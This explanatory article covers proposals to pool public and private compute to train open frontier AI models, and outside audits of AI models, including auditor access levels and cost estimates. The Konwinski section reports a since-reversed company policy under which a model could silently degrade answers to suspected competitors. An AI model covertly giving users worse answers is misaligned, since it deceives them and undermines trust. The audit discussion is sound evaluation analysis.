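# Shared public computing for open frontier AI models, and outside audits of AI models

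## What a computing consortium and an outside audit are

A computing consortium is a body whose members pool computers, money or both under agreed rules. Scientists have shared supercomputers this way for decades. Several researchers, companies and governments now propose using a consortium to train a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time) in the open, with no single company owning it. An outside audit is an assessment of an AI developer's models or practices by people the developer does not employ. The auditors test these against a stated claim or standard and report their conclusion. Both proposals respond to the complaint that a few companies build the most capable models, and that outsiders can neither build a comparable model nor check what those companies say about theirs.

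### Training and compute

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected calculating units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights together determine how the model behaves. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a language model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Post-training then uses smaller and more selective material, such as example answers, human ratings, or problems whose solutions a computer can check. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use, a stage engineers call inference, but every answer still takes computation.

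Compute is the processing power that all this uses. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or in accelerator-hours. An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU). The number of operations needed for pre-training grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. A single chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work among thousands. Usually, each group of chips processes its own portion of the text, and then all the groups combine their corrections to the weights before the next step begins. A slow connection anywhere leaves expensive chips idle, so a large run normally needs many accelerators close together, with fast links between them, for weeks or months.

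Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. The report also finds that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. A developer that wants to stay near the frontier therefore has to pay for much more than one big training run, including failed experiments.

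Countries can save money by sharing the cost of training a model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo on the website of Oxford's AI governance initiative, point out that the cost of inference rises with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training does not. Ten countries that train one model together pay the fixed cost of training once instead of ten times, though each still pays for its own use.

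### Who has the compute

Abecassis and colleagues report that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Their global figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI computing clusters. The chart in the memo measures compute in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would have the same rated speed as the chips being counted. For October 2025, it shows 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined.

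Those counts are a sample totaling about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to roughly 20 million, so the percentages describe less than a tenth of the total. A different method gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records, published in October 2026, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese share is less certain because smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's stock.

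Ownership is also concentrated by company. Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest runs things like recommendation systems and smaller companies' models.

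There is compute outside the frontier companies, but it is scattered, and very few other organizations control a large amount of it. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents across all its work. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 GPUs. If each of those counts as one H100, OpenAI had about seventy times as much compute.

Two trends make it harder for a public body to catch up. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI. At that rate, a machine that isn't expanded falls to less than a tenth of its original share of the total in two years. Chips are also scarce. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that rising costs may price out researchers and scientists, the people most likely to want a share in a consortium.

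### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, stays on computers that its developer controls. Outsiders use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. They can ask the model anything the developer permits, but they cannot see its weights or keep a copy to repeat a test after the developer changes or withdraws it.

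Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds open models, lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as examples. People with suitable hardware can study the internals of these models, train them further for their own purposes and keep using a version for as long as they like. DeepSeek's licence lets people modify and sell the model freely, while Kimi K3's requires some companies above a revenue threshold to make a separate agreement. Under any licence, the developer cannot recall the weights after release. Whether that makes release too dangerous is a separate dispute.

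Nobody can tell from the weights alone what text went into a model or how the developer trained it. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and method. Examples are OLMo, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. An outsider can search such a model's data for the source of an odd behaviour or, given enough compute, change one part of the data, code or method and train the model again. If the project also publishes its checkpoints, researchers can see when in training an ability appeared. Many people, including Lambert, call these models "open source", and *Public AI*, a German foundation's white paper (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), does the same. But companies have also used that phrase for releases of weights alone, so "fully open" is harder to misread. Some models fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models,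 for which Nvidia releases much of the data but not all of it.

### What an auditor needs to see

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "test" loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such terms more strictly. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for its training compute. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment may include either or both, and an audit is a systematic assessment that gives other people grounds to rely on its conclusion. An outside assessor works from outside the company, while an embedded assessor works inside it for weeks or months with some of the access that staff have.

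How much an auditor can find depends partly on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by the techniques it permits. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. For example, an auditor might send a model a thousand requests for help with a crime and count how many it answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the least that an informative audit requires, because it provides evidence about the actual system.

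White-box access also lets the auditor inspect and alter the model's weights and internal activity. If the model refuses all thousand requests, it may lack the knowledge, or post-training may have taught it to refuse without removing the knowledge. An auditor with the weights can train the model a little further on examples in which it complies, and see whether it then gives the dangerous answers. Casper and colleagues also describe arrangements in between. In grey-box access, the developer reveals a few internal numbers, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. The developer can also let the auditor run any procedure on the weights through an interface that prevents copying, which gives nearly all the benefits of white-box access with less risk of theft.

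Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, logs and staff. An auditor with the training data can check, for example, whether it included the questions from a public exam. If it did, a high score on that exam means little. White-box access can't replace this, because an auditor who has all of a model's weights may still be unable to establish what its developer trained it on.

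The forms of release therefore correspond only partly to the forms of access. A public API gives everyone black-box access, within the provider's rules. Open weights give everyone white-box access. A fully open release adds much of what lies outside the box, but not access to the staff, the internal emails or the model versions the developer withheld.

### Sharing out computer time and pooling it

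Governments already pay for AI computing. A shorter essay on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Public AI*, lists the pilot of the National AI Research Resource in the United States, the European AI Factories, Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy and India's Open Cloud Compute. Such programmes mostly divide computer time among many projects that run side by side. Research groups and small companies apply, and the programme grants each a number of hours. The proposals for an open frontier model would instead pool computing, so that one project could use most or all of one or several machines for a single large training run.

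The same hardware can produce very different things depending on whether many projects share it or a single training run uses all of it. Jupiter's 24,000 GPUs would supply about 210 million GPU-hours in a year without interruptions. If 200 projects shared them equally, each would have about a million GPU-hours, the same as 120 GPUs running all year, which is plenty for many kinds of research. But the 200 small models that might result would not be equivalent to one large model trained on the whole machine with the same total GPU-hours.

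Pooling also requires members to agree on one model, its data, its release and its safeguards, decisions that a grant programme can avoid. Other users have to wait during the large run, and if it fails, it can waste most of the year's computing hours, whereas a failed grant wastes only a small part. Sieker and colleagues ask governments for more compute for research institutions and for a "capstone" model, fully open and close to the frontier. Unless total compute grows, whatever is used for one is unavailable for the other. Abecassis and colleagues expect five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. These would ease the problem, but their operators may not reserve them for a single run.

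Members can pool money to build or rent one large machine, or keep their own machines and connect them. Abecassis and colleagues favour a few core facilities. They think sites in different countries could share some of the pre-training over a network, while each site runs fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and inference separately. They concede that compute in one place will continue to perform better.

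### Where the two proposals meet

The owner of a closed model decides who may examine more than its inputs and outputs. Developers currently usually grant that access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues describe, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. More compute would not give an auditor this access. An auditor can examine an open model without permission but needs enough hardware to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes at least thirteen of them. Retraining it in full takes several times more, and repeating part of the original training takes more still.

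A consortium could supply that compute. A grant-giving programme would suit the job better than a pooled one, because auditors need many moderate allocations at short notice. The consortium would have to reserve the hours in advance, or the next training run would use them up.

The consortium itself would also need an audit. Brundage and colleagues wrote their framework for closed models and say that only part of it carries over to open ones, but their argument for examining whole organisations applies here. A model can do harm even if it is never released to the public, and testing the model alone does not reveal how its developer guards it or decides what is safe. Published weights would not show whether a member had taken an early checkpoint for private use, or whether the contributed machines had spent their hours on the agreed run. Members who contributed money rather than computers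 would have little means of finding out. The consortium also could not simply appoint the auditors to whom it grants computer time, because they would then depend on the consortium for the computing they need to do their work, much as a private company's auditor depends on the client for the fee.

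## The proposals for a shared open frontier model

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the German association LAION published a petition for a public facility that would train open models like it. LAION was best known for a public dataset that others had used to train image generators. In *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), Open Future described the petition as an alternative to an open letter that had just called for a moratorium on AI research.

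In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and any other willing countries to fund a shared computing facility. It would be patterned on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and have at least 100,000 accelerators. Specialists in machine learning and supercomputing would run it, and elected institutions in the member countries would oversee them. The facility would release its models openly and let researchers see the training data. It would also have safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where experts would study dangerous developments and publish their findings.

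Schuhmann and colleagues left out much of what a treaty would have to settle. They gave no formula for dividing the cost and no procedure for choosing what to train. They wanted both open release and restricted laboratories for high-risk work, but didn't explain who would decide that a model was too dangerous to release. The location could also have caused trouble. In heise online's *Top researchers on the AI Act*, Jenia Jitsev, who co-wrote the petition, said that a system of GPT-4's size needed one powerful machine in one place. In the same article, the machine-learning professor Bernhard Schölkopf doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on a site. He wanted several large clusters, so that one project couldn't block the only machine for months.

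The petition collected 3,627 signatures, but the organisers never submitted it, according to its hosting page, openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023). Its target is also out of date, since a hundred thousand H100s would be about a seventeenth of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Later proposals mostly keep LAION's aim but suggest different sources of funding.

### Companies as funders

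Nathan Lambert thinks companies will eventually pay for open models together because no company will keep paying alone. He made this argument in April 2026 in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, in his newsletter Interconnects, after a conversation with Percy Liang, the Stanford professor who leads the fully open Marin project. A company that gives away its best model gives up the revenue it could earn by selling access. As models improve, that revenue grows, and so does the cost of training the next model. Lambert therefore expects more companies to release small models, which complement their paid products, and fewer to release fully open models near the frontier.

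As evidence, Lambert notes that Meta shifted its focus away from Llama and that well-known researchers left Qwen and Ai2. He also considers the funding of the Chinese startups Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai precarious. Nvidia has the best reason to continue, because open models create demand for its chips, but Lambert can imagine it stopping too. Its models might compete with those of its biggest customers, or those customers might build their own chips and cut off the profits that pay for the models. Nvidia might also decide to keep its models to itself if they become good enough.

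The evidence since April is mixed. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months between open-weight and closed models, and reports that a major American lab had returned to releasing weights. This is hardly a collapse, although Lambert expected the change to take years. His case is stronger for fully open models, because Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

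Under Lambert's plan, each company would pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if the consortium grew large enough. In return, it might get some influence over development, such as the sizes of the models, or early access so that it could prepare its own software. Lambert doesn't specify voting rules, the length of early access or a minimum payment. He says his first instinct is that the idea will fail, because training a good model takes intense focus on one's own needs and a consortium would try to serve everyone. He still calls a consortium inevitable, because he expects demand for open models to grow as fewer companies can afford to make them. But even if many companies want an open model, each may prefer that the others pay for it.

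A smaller version already exists, with one company paying for the computing. NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition in March with eight members: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia and Mistral would build the first base model (a model that has finished pre-training but not post-training) on Nvidia's cloud. The others would help with post-training. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, promised evaluation data, and Sarvam offered its work on Indian languages. The model would be openly released and become the foundation of Nvidia's Nemotron 4 family.

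The announcement describes shared "expertise, data and compute", but it lists only data, evaluations, research and staff as members' contributions, not compute. Members "may" contribute these, but the announcement doesn't require them to. It also doesn't describe a vote or a way to overrule Nvidia. The legal notice at the end leaves the release and timing of products to Nvidia's sole discretion. Companies routinely put such notices in press releases, so this one is weak evidence of Nvidia's intentions, but it means members can't rely on the announcement if Nvidia changes its plans.

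Several readers who commented on the Interconnects post argued that members would keep their best work for themselves. One compared the plan with the Linux Foundation, which supports the shared core of the Linux operating system. Companies can cooperate on that core because they compete on the products they build around it. AI companies compete on the model itself, the reader argued, so each has a reason to keep the shared model a little worse than its own. This argument applies to Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines, which build models, and Nvidia's announcement says that members will keep developing their own. It applies much less to a bank or a carmaker that only wants to use a good model. A consortium of users would have less reason to hold back work, but it would have fewer people who know how to train a model.

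### Researchers and the public as funders

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries more about who controls AI research than about what companies pay for it. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) proposes a "research commons" that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale computing, state-of-the-art models and operational support. Public investment, philanthropy and companies would all help pay for it. Konwinski doesn't expect the commons to match the budgets of the largest companies, and hopes that scarcity will push researchers toward designs and safety techniques that those companies overlook.

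Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and he rejects openness at all costs. But he thinks of safety as error correction, which works better when more capable people can look for errors. His example of what he fears is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He doesn't say in his own proposal who would decide what the commons trains or who could stop a release.

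The participants in a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to build the commons, according to the essay Konwinski published the next day. He already runs the Laude Institute, which funds research and to which he pledged $100 million of his own money. Maginative, in *Databricks Co-founder Launches Laude Institute, Stakes His Own $100 Million*, reports that the institute's first large grant gives a Berkeley laboratory $3 million a year for five years. The institute has also funded 15 research teams, according to Sources, in *Fight to keep AI research open*. These are substantial research grants, but the whole $100 million would cover about a tenth of one leading training run in 2026, based on a projection in the Oxford memo by Abecassis and colleagues. In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative, in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), joined a university-led group in calling for more American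 open models and for new partners from industry, academia and government, but named no sum or funder.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks for more openness than the others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had published a letter supporting open AI models, and most large technology companies signed it. In *Public Intelligence*, on his blog argmin, Recht urged the signatories to also support an "open corpus", training text that anyone could use. He considers data the hardest part. Closed developers have trained on pirated books and defended the practice as fair use, an exception in American copyright law. A consortium that published its corpus would show copyright holders which of their works it had used. Recht wants the law to give open projects the same access as closed ones, and acknowledges this would require a long argument about copyright.

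He worries less about computing. He writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot arguably trained models for less than $10 million, and that an industrial consortium would cost each member a tiny fraction of its reserves. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company that needed only $10 million wouldn't need a consortium. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that began in August 2025, calls the often-quoted $5 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 a misleading measure of what it takes to develop such a model.

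The ATOM Project estimates that a laboratory needs at least 10,000 leading GPUs to enter the field, so that it can run experiments alongside a large training run. It wants several American laboratories to have that many each, with money from companies, philanthropists and government agencies. The campaign favours several laboratories partly because others would remain if one failed, and also because teams of fifty to a few hundred people can move faster than one huge organisation. Spreading the same GPUs over many small projects wouldn't produce a leading model. The campaign's prominent supporters include Liang and the chief executive of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its plan has no common governing body, so it avoids disputes about what to train, but it requires funding several programmes instead of one.

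In Europe, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's white paper *Public AI* sets the more modest goal that at least one model like the "capstone" it asks governments for should always exist. New public institutions would coordinate investment in open-source projects, public computing and skilled staff. The white paper grades AI projects on six levels of "publicness". OLMo reaches only the fifth because its developer rents commercial computers, while Spain's Alia reaches the sixth because it was built with public data on public machines. A government could meet the main goal without training anything, as long as somebody else kept releasing a suitable model. The policy would cost little in years when that happened, but every government would also have a reason to wait for another to act.

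### States as funders

Abecassis and colleagues address their plan to "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some computing but not enough of either to keep up alone. Each country could contribute money, computing, data or staff to a shared pool, and the more it contributed, the more access and licensing rights it would get. Member states would oversee the partnership, but appointed leaders could run it without seeking every government's agreement. In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues warn against the slow consensus and short-term funding that have hampered earlier international projects.

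The case for the plan is that countries without it face risks whether or not they use foreign models. If they buy American or Chinese models, the supplier can restrict access, copy sensitive data or raise the price, but if they avoid foreign models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues don't think that foreign open-weight models solve this, because licences can forbid military use and governments may stop companies from releasing models that could help build weapons. The second problem would also apply to the partnership, because its own security agencies would see the same danger in releasing its weights.

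The model the memo describes in most detail is jointly owned, though people sometimes cite the memo in favour of an open frontier model. The memo does not commit the project to open release. Under a note near the end, the founding members would choose among licensing, central hosting, open release and combinations of these, and the memo assumes licensing only for illustration. Elsewhere, it offers members' industries privileged access.

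Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), a related proposal, puts more weight on openness. In it, Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle call for an international public-private laboratory, built on open infrastructure and run by countries such as Canada, Japan, Singapore and the members of the EU. They argue that these countries already spend heavily on national AI programmes but split the money between small startups and big industrial alliances, and that few of the programmes matter at the frontier. *Building CERN for AI*, one of the more expensive proposals, comes from the Centre for Future Generations, which estimates that a European laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. The centre recommends setting it up as a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form, with tiers of membership so that it could admit more countries while protecting sensitive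 technology.

### How the terms compare

| Proposal | Who pays | What members pool | Who decides what to train | Who gets the result | Safety and outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuhmann and colleagues | States | Money for one facility | Expert operators under elected institutions | Everyone | Safety laboratories with security levels; public findings |
| Lambert, Interconnects | Companies that use models | Money | Members have some influence | Everyone, perhaps members first | Open models help safety research |
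| NVIDIA | Nvidia, for computing | Data, evaluations, expertise | Nvidia and Mistral build the first base model | Everyone, when Nvidia chooses | No terms |
| Konwinski | Governments, donors, companies | Computing, models, staff | No rule | The research community and the wider economy | Many researchers looking for errors |
| Recht, argmin | Technology companies, investors | Computing and training text | No rule | Everyone, including the training text | No terms |
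| The ATOM Project | Companies, donors, agencies | Nothing; each laboratory has its own GPUs | Each laboratory | Everyone, within 6 to 12 months of funding | Worries about hidden flaws in Chinese models |
| *Public AI* | Governments and other funders | Computing, data, skills | New coordinating institutions | Everyone | Transparent governance and public accountability |
| Abecassis and colleagues | States | Computing, staff, data | Appointed leaders under state oversight | Members, under licence, unless founders choose otherwise | Reliability as a research goal |

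Abecassis and colleagues come closest to a rule for dividing the costs, but they leave open whether the public gets the weights. Those who commit firmly to releasing everything are vague about why any particular organisation should pay. The two issues are probably linked, because a partnership that gives its model away can't tie each member's access to its contribution, as one that charges can, and has to offer members something else.

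The proposals include only limited safety terms. Lambert, Konwinski, Recht and Nvidia give no outside assessor the right to examine the model before its release. Schuhmann and colleagues come closest to outside review by proposing restricted laboratories and elected overseers, but the people checking the model would still work for the facility that built it.

### Why would a tenth member pay?

In economics, a free rider is someone who benefits from a shared good without paying for it. Open weights are an extreme case of a shared good, because a thousand companies can download the same file without leaving less for anyone else.

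Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run of 2026 will cost about $1.1 billion, including hardware and electricity but not staff. Ten members splitting that equally would pay $110 million each. If the model is worth $300 million to each of them, each would gain $190 million after paying its share. But if one leaves and the other nine cover the gap, the one that left still gets the full $300 million of value without paying, and the others pay about $122 million each. If every member leaves for the same reason, the model won't be built.

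Perhaps the other nine wouldn't cover the gap, and the run would shrink by a tenth. The memo's projection has the cost of the leading run growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, it takes about six weeks for the cost to grow from $990 million to $1.1 billion. So the company that leaves saves $110 million and gets a model on the scale that the frontier reached about six weeks earlier. (Spending is only a rough guide to ability, and a well-run project could easily make up the difference.)

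With fifty members, each pays only $22 million, which is why Lambert's lower fraction sounds attractive. But one member's departure then removes only 2% of the budget, equal to about eight days of growth. In both cases a member pays roughly $2.5 million for each day by which its contribution advances the model. Most companies would never train a frontier model alone, so their realistic alternative to joining is to wait and download the shared model. Lambert instead compares a member's share with the cost of training one alone, which makes a fiftieth look like a bargain.

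One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if all ten companies sign. Each company then chooses between $190 million and nothing, so signing is the obvious choice. The threat is hard to make believable, though, because nine companies that badly want a model will be tempted to go ahead without the tenth. The contract also does nothing about an eleventh company that nobody invited.

Early access gives members an advantage over outsiders but not over each other, because every member has the model. If members get the weights three months before the public, each company in a group of ten pays about $37 million per month of early access, and each in a group of fifty pays about $7 million. A cloud provider that could sell access to the model from the first day might find this worthwhile, but a university or hospital almost certainly wouldn't.

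A longer delay would make membership more valuable but would undermine the consortium's purpose. Suppose the consortium's model matched the best closed model on the day it finished training, and the consortium then withheld the weights for four months. The public would receive a model about four months behind the frontier, which is where Mozilla's report already puts open-weight models on average. Outsiders might still gain the training data and code, but not a more capable model.

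Influence over model sizes is harder to get without joining. A phone maker may need a model small enough to run on a handset, and a company outside the consortium has to accept whatever sizes the members chose. However, one member among fifty has little influence, and if the consortium builds something for each of them, it faces the problem Lambert himself worries about, which is trying to serve every possible user. After the release, an outsider can also make a smaller version by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The result may be worse than a model designed for the purpose, but it costs far less than $110 million.

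The security-of-supply argument should persuade governments more than companies. Once the weights are public, outsiders can keep using them as securely as members can, so members are paying for the next model, and each member's payment only slightly raises the chance that there will be one. To use invented figures, a company with $300 million at stake should pay $110 million only if doing so raises that chance by more than about 37 percentage points. For a state that would lose $10 billion if foreign suppliers cut it off, just over one point is enough. However, a government that cares that much about supply may also want to keep the model for its allies, which again raises the question of licensing.

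Free riding is getting easier. In *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, Schneider suggests that universities share the cost of running existing open-weight models. He thinks these models, many of them Chinese or European, are good enough for most students and researchers. The plan is sensible for a university, but each university that follows it has less reason to help pay for a new model.

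Companies give large amounts to shared projects when the gift helps their own business. Eleven have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, a US government programme for science, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD account for $1.5 billion of it. At face value, the total would pay for two leading training runs in 2026. But credits cost a company less than their face value, especially if it has spare capacity, and they introduce scientists to its products. Contributors such as OpenAI and Anthropic also aren't funding an open competitor to their own models through the programme. A chipmaker may gain enough from an open model to pay for most of it alone. That would avoid the free-rider problem, but the model would again depend on one sponsor. The Manhattan Institute's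 *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes avoiding membership fees by offering closed developers protection from antitrust law in return for regular open releases.

### CERN and Airbus

CERN seems to show that countries will pay for knowledge that everyone can use. Its 1953 convention commits member states to yearly contributions scaled to national income and gives each state one vote on the council. It also requires CERN to make its results generally available, so physicists in countries that have never paid can read about the Higgs boson for free.

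Members do get benefits that outsiders don't. Their scientists help to run the experiments, their citizens get jobs at the laboratory and their companies compete for contracts to build the equipment. A model consortium could offer similar benefits, and Abecassis and colleagues emphasise skilled researchers and spillovers to local firms. The comparison works better for a shared computing facility and the experience of using it than for the weights, which are just as useful to governments that don't join.

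Airbus solved its money problem more simply, by selling aircraft. French and German leaders, joined later by the Spanish and British, backed a consortium because no European manufacturer could compete with Boeing on its own. The partners divided the work, and their governments lent money for new designs. An airline in a country that had contributed nothing still had to buy Airbus planes. A jointly owned model that members license to others could work the same way, but an open model couldn't, because anyone with enough hardware could run it and sell the service without paying the members.

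Both comparisons also fail because AI models become outdated much faster than colliders or aircraft designs. CERN started its largest collider in 2008 and was still using it in the 2020s. Airbus has sold versions of its A320 since the 1980s. When assets last this long, members can spend years negotiating and pay off the cost over decades. In AI, according to Mozilla, the gap between open and closed models resets with every release cycle. A consortium that spent two years agreeing on a treaty and then trained a single model would have little to offer a year later.

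Members would therefore have to commit to a series of increasingly expensive models. Under the projection in the Oxford memo, the leading run costs $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. A member with a one-tenth share would pay $110 million, $280 million and $660 million in those years, or just over $1 billion in total. If members kept their budgets at the 2026 level, as members of a scientific laboratory usually do, their combined budget in 2028 would pay for a sixth of a leading run. Abecassis and colleagues themselves advise caution about these figures, and they note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026.

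They answer that the partnership need not match every leading training run. It could use many small experiments and a few large models to look for new methods in areas such as reliability. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the same plan and cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that clever design can make up for smaller budgets. But each was a company with a single management, so their results are weak evidence of what a partnership of governments could achieve. The memo accepts that CERN and Airbus would need significant changes to reach the necessary speed.

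### Could a public body do the work?

Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who moved from government supercomputing to the AI infrastructure business, thinks most proposals for public AI underestimate the work. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) mentions several possible forms of public AI, including a government-backed language model service, a national AI agency and library-like organisations that help people use a variety of models. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood responded to a more ambitious proposal, a September 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. As he describes it, the report calls for the US government to build its own AI industry, from chips to applications, and to regulate private companies like public utilities.

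Lockwood's main objection is staffing. He argues that a government can't simply buy AI expertise, and that people it trains will leave when companies offer them more. It would have to pay them more than the president earns. Even that wouldn't be enough, because ambitious engineers dislike working in a slow organisation where nobody deals with colleagues who perform badly. The pay problem is real, and probably worse than when he wrote. Sources reports that AI companies now pay more than ten times as much as universities, up from two or three times a decade ago.

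Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one, and they think a well-funded project with an inspiring purpose could bring many of them home. The figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts a French researcher who has spent ten years at an American company, whether or not she wants to leave. Citation counts also favor people who publish, but a large training run depends on engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, and some of the best of these engineers publish very little.

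Lockwood argues that governments work by consensus and so move at the pace of the slowest participant, while AI would advance faster. This objection applies to nearly every international plan. Governments also sometimes fail to pass a budget. If a resulting shutdown stopped Jupiter for two weeks, the members would lose about 8 million GPU-hours and still have to pay for the machine. Setting money aside for several years would reduce this risk, but parliaments rarely like to give up control of spending for so long.

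Lockwood also objects to duplication, because most of the money in a complete public AI system would go into copying computers and models that private companies already have. *Public AI*, published the following year, avoids part of this objection. It builds on the Vanderbilt proposal among others, but recommends coordinating existing public and private organisations rather than complete public ownership. A consortium could rent computers, use open-source software and concentrate its own effort on the model. Lockwood would presumably approve of the first two, since he praises PyTorch, an open-source tool for training models that companies and universities maintain together. He would still object to the model, because he calls it intractable for a government to compete with the largest AI companies in order to inspect a frontier model thoroughly. He recommends earning the companies' trust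 and working with them instead.

Lockwood's own examples suggest a way around some of these problems. The US Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it. A consortium could similarly set the purpose and budget and hire an independent operator, which would have more freedom over pay and daily decisions than a ministry has. Lockwood presents no data on how such laboratories compare with AI companies in hiring, and he says he is an expert in neither AI nor policy. As a test, he would like to see one of the ten fastest supercomputers, at a government laboratory, train a model with a trillion weights to completion, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper about it.

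## Calculations of what a frontier model would cost a consortium

The price of Lockwood's test, or of any other training run, depends mainly on how many accelerator-hours it takes. Anyone can estimate these from the number of operations in the run and the speed of the chips:

accelerator-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The peak is the speed on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is less than one because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

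The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated for any model by September 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of that size would take about 347 million chip-hours, or 145 days on 100,000 chips. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $0.7 billion.

These numbers are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The top of both ranges gives 396 million GPU-hours, a little more than the example.

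The result is sensitive to utilisation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also assumes 40%, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the pre-training of Chinese models. They chose a low range because the H800, the chip they assume for those models, has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. A consortium whose machines had slow links between them might also have low utilisation. At 15%, the example takes 926 million hours and costs $1.9 billion. But an H100's peak speed about doubles with less precise 8-bit numbers, so training with them would roughly halve the hours if utilisation stayed the same.

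Two dollars an hour is also too low now. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the middle half of H100 rental contracts priced at $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October 2026 prices of $2.74 for completed rentals and $3.53 for advertised ones, though it doesn't name the indexes it used. The example would cost $0.95 billion at $2.74 an hour and $1.23 billion at $3.53.

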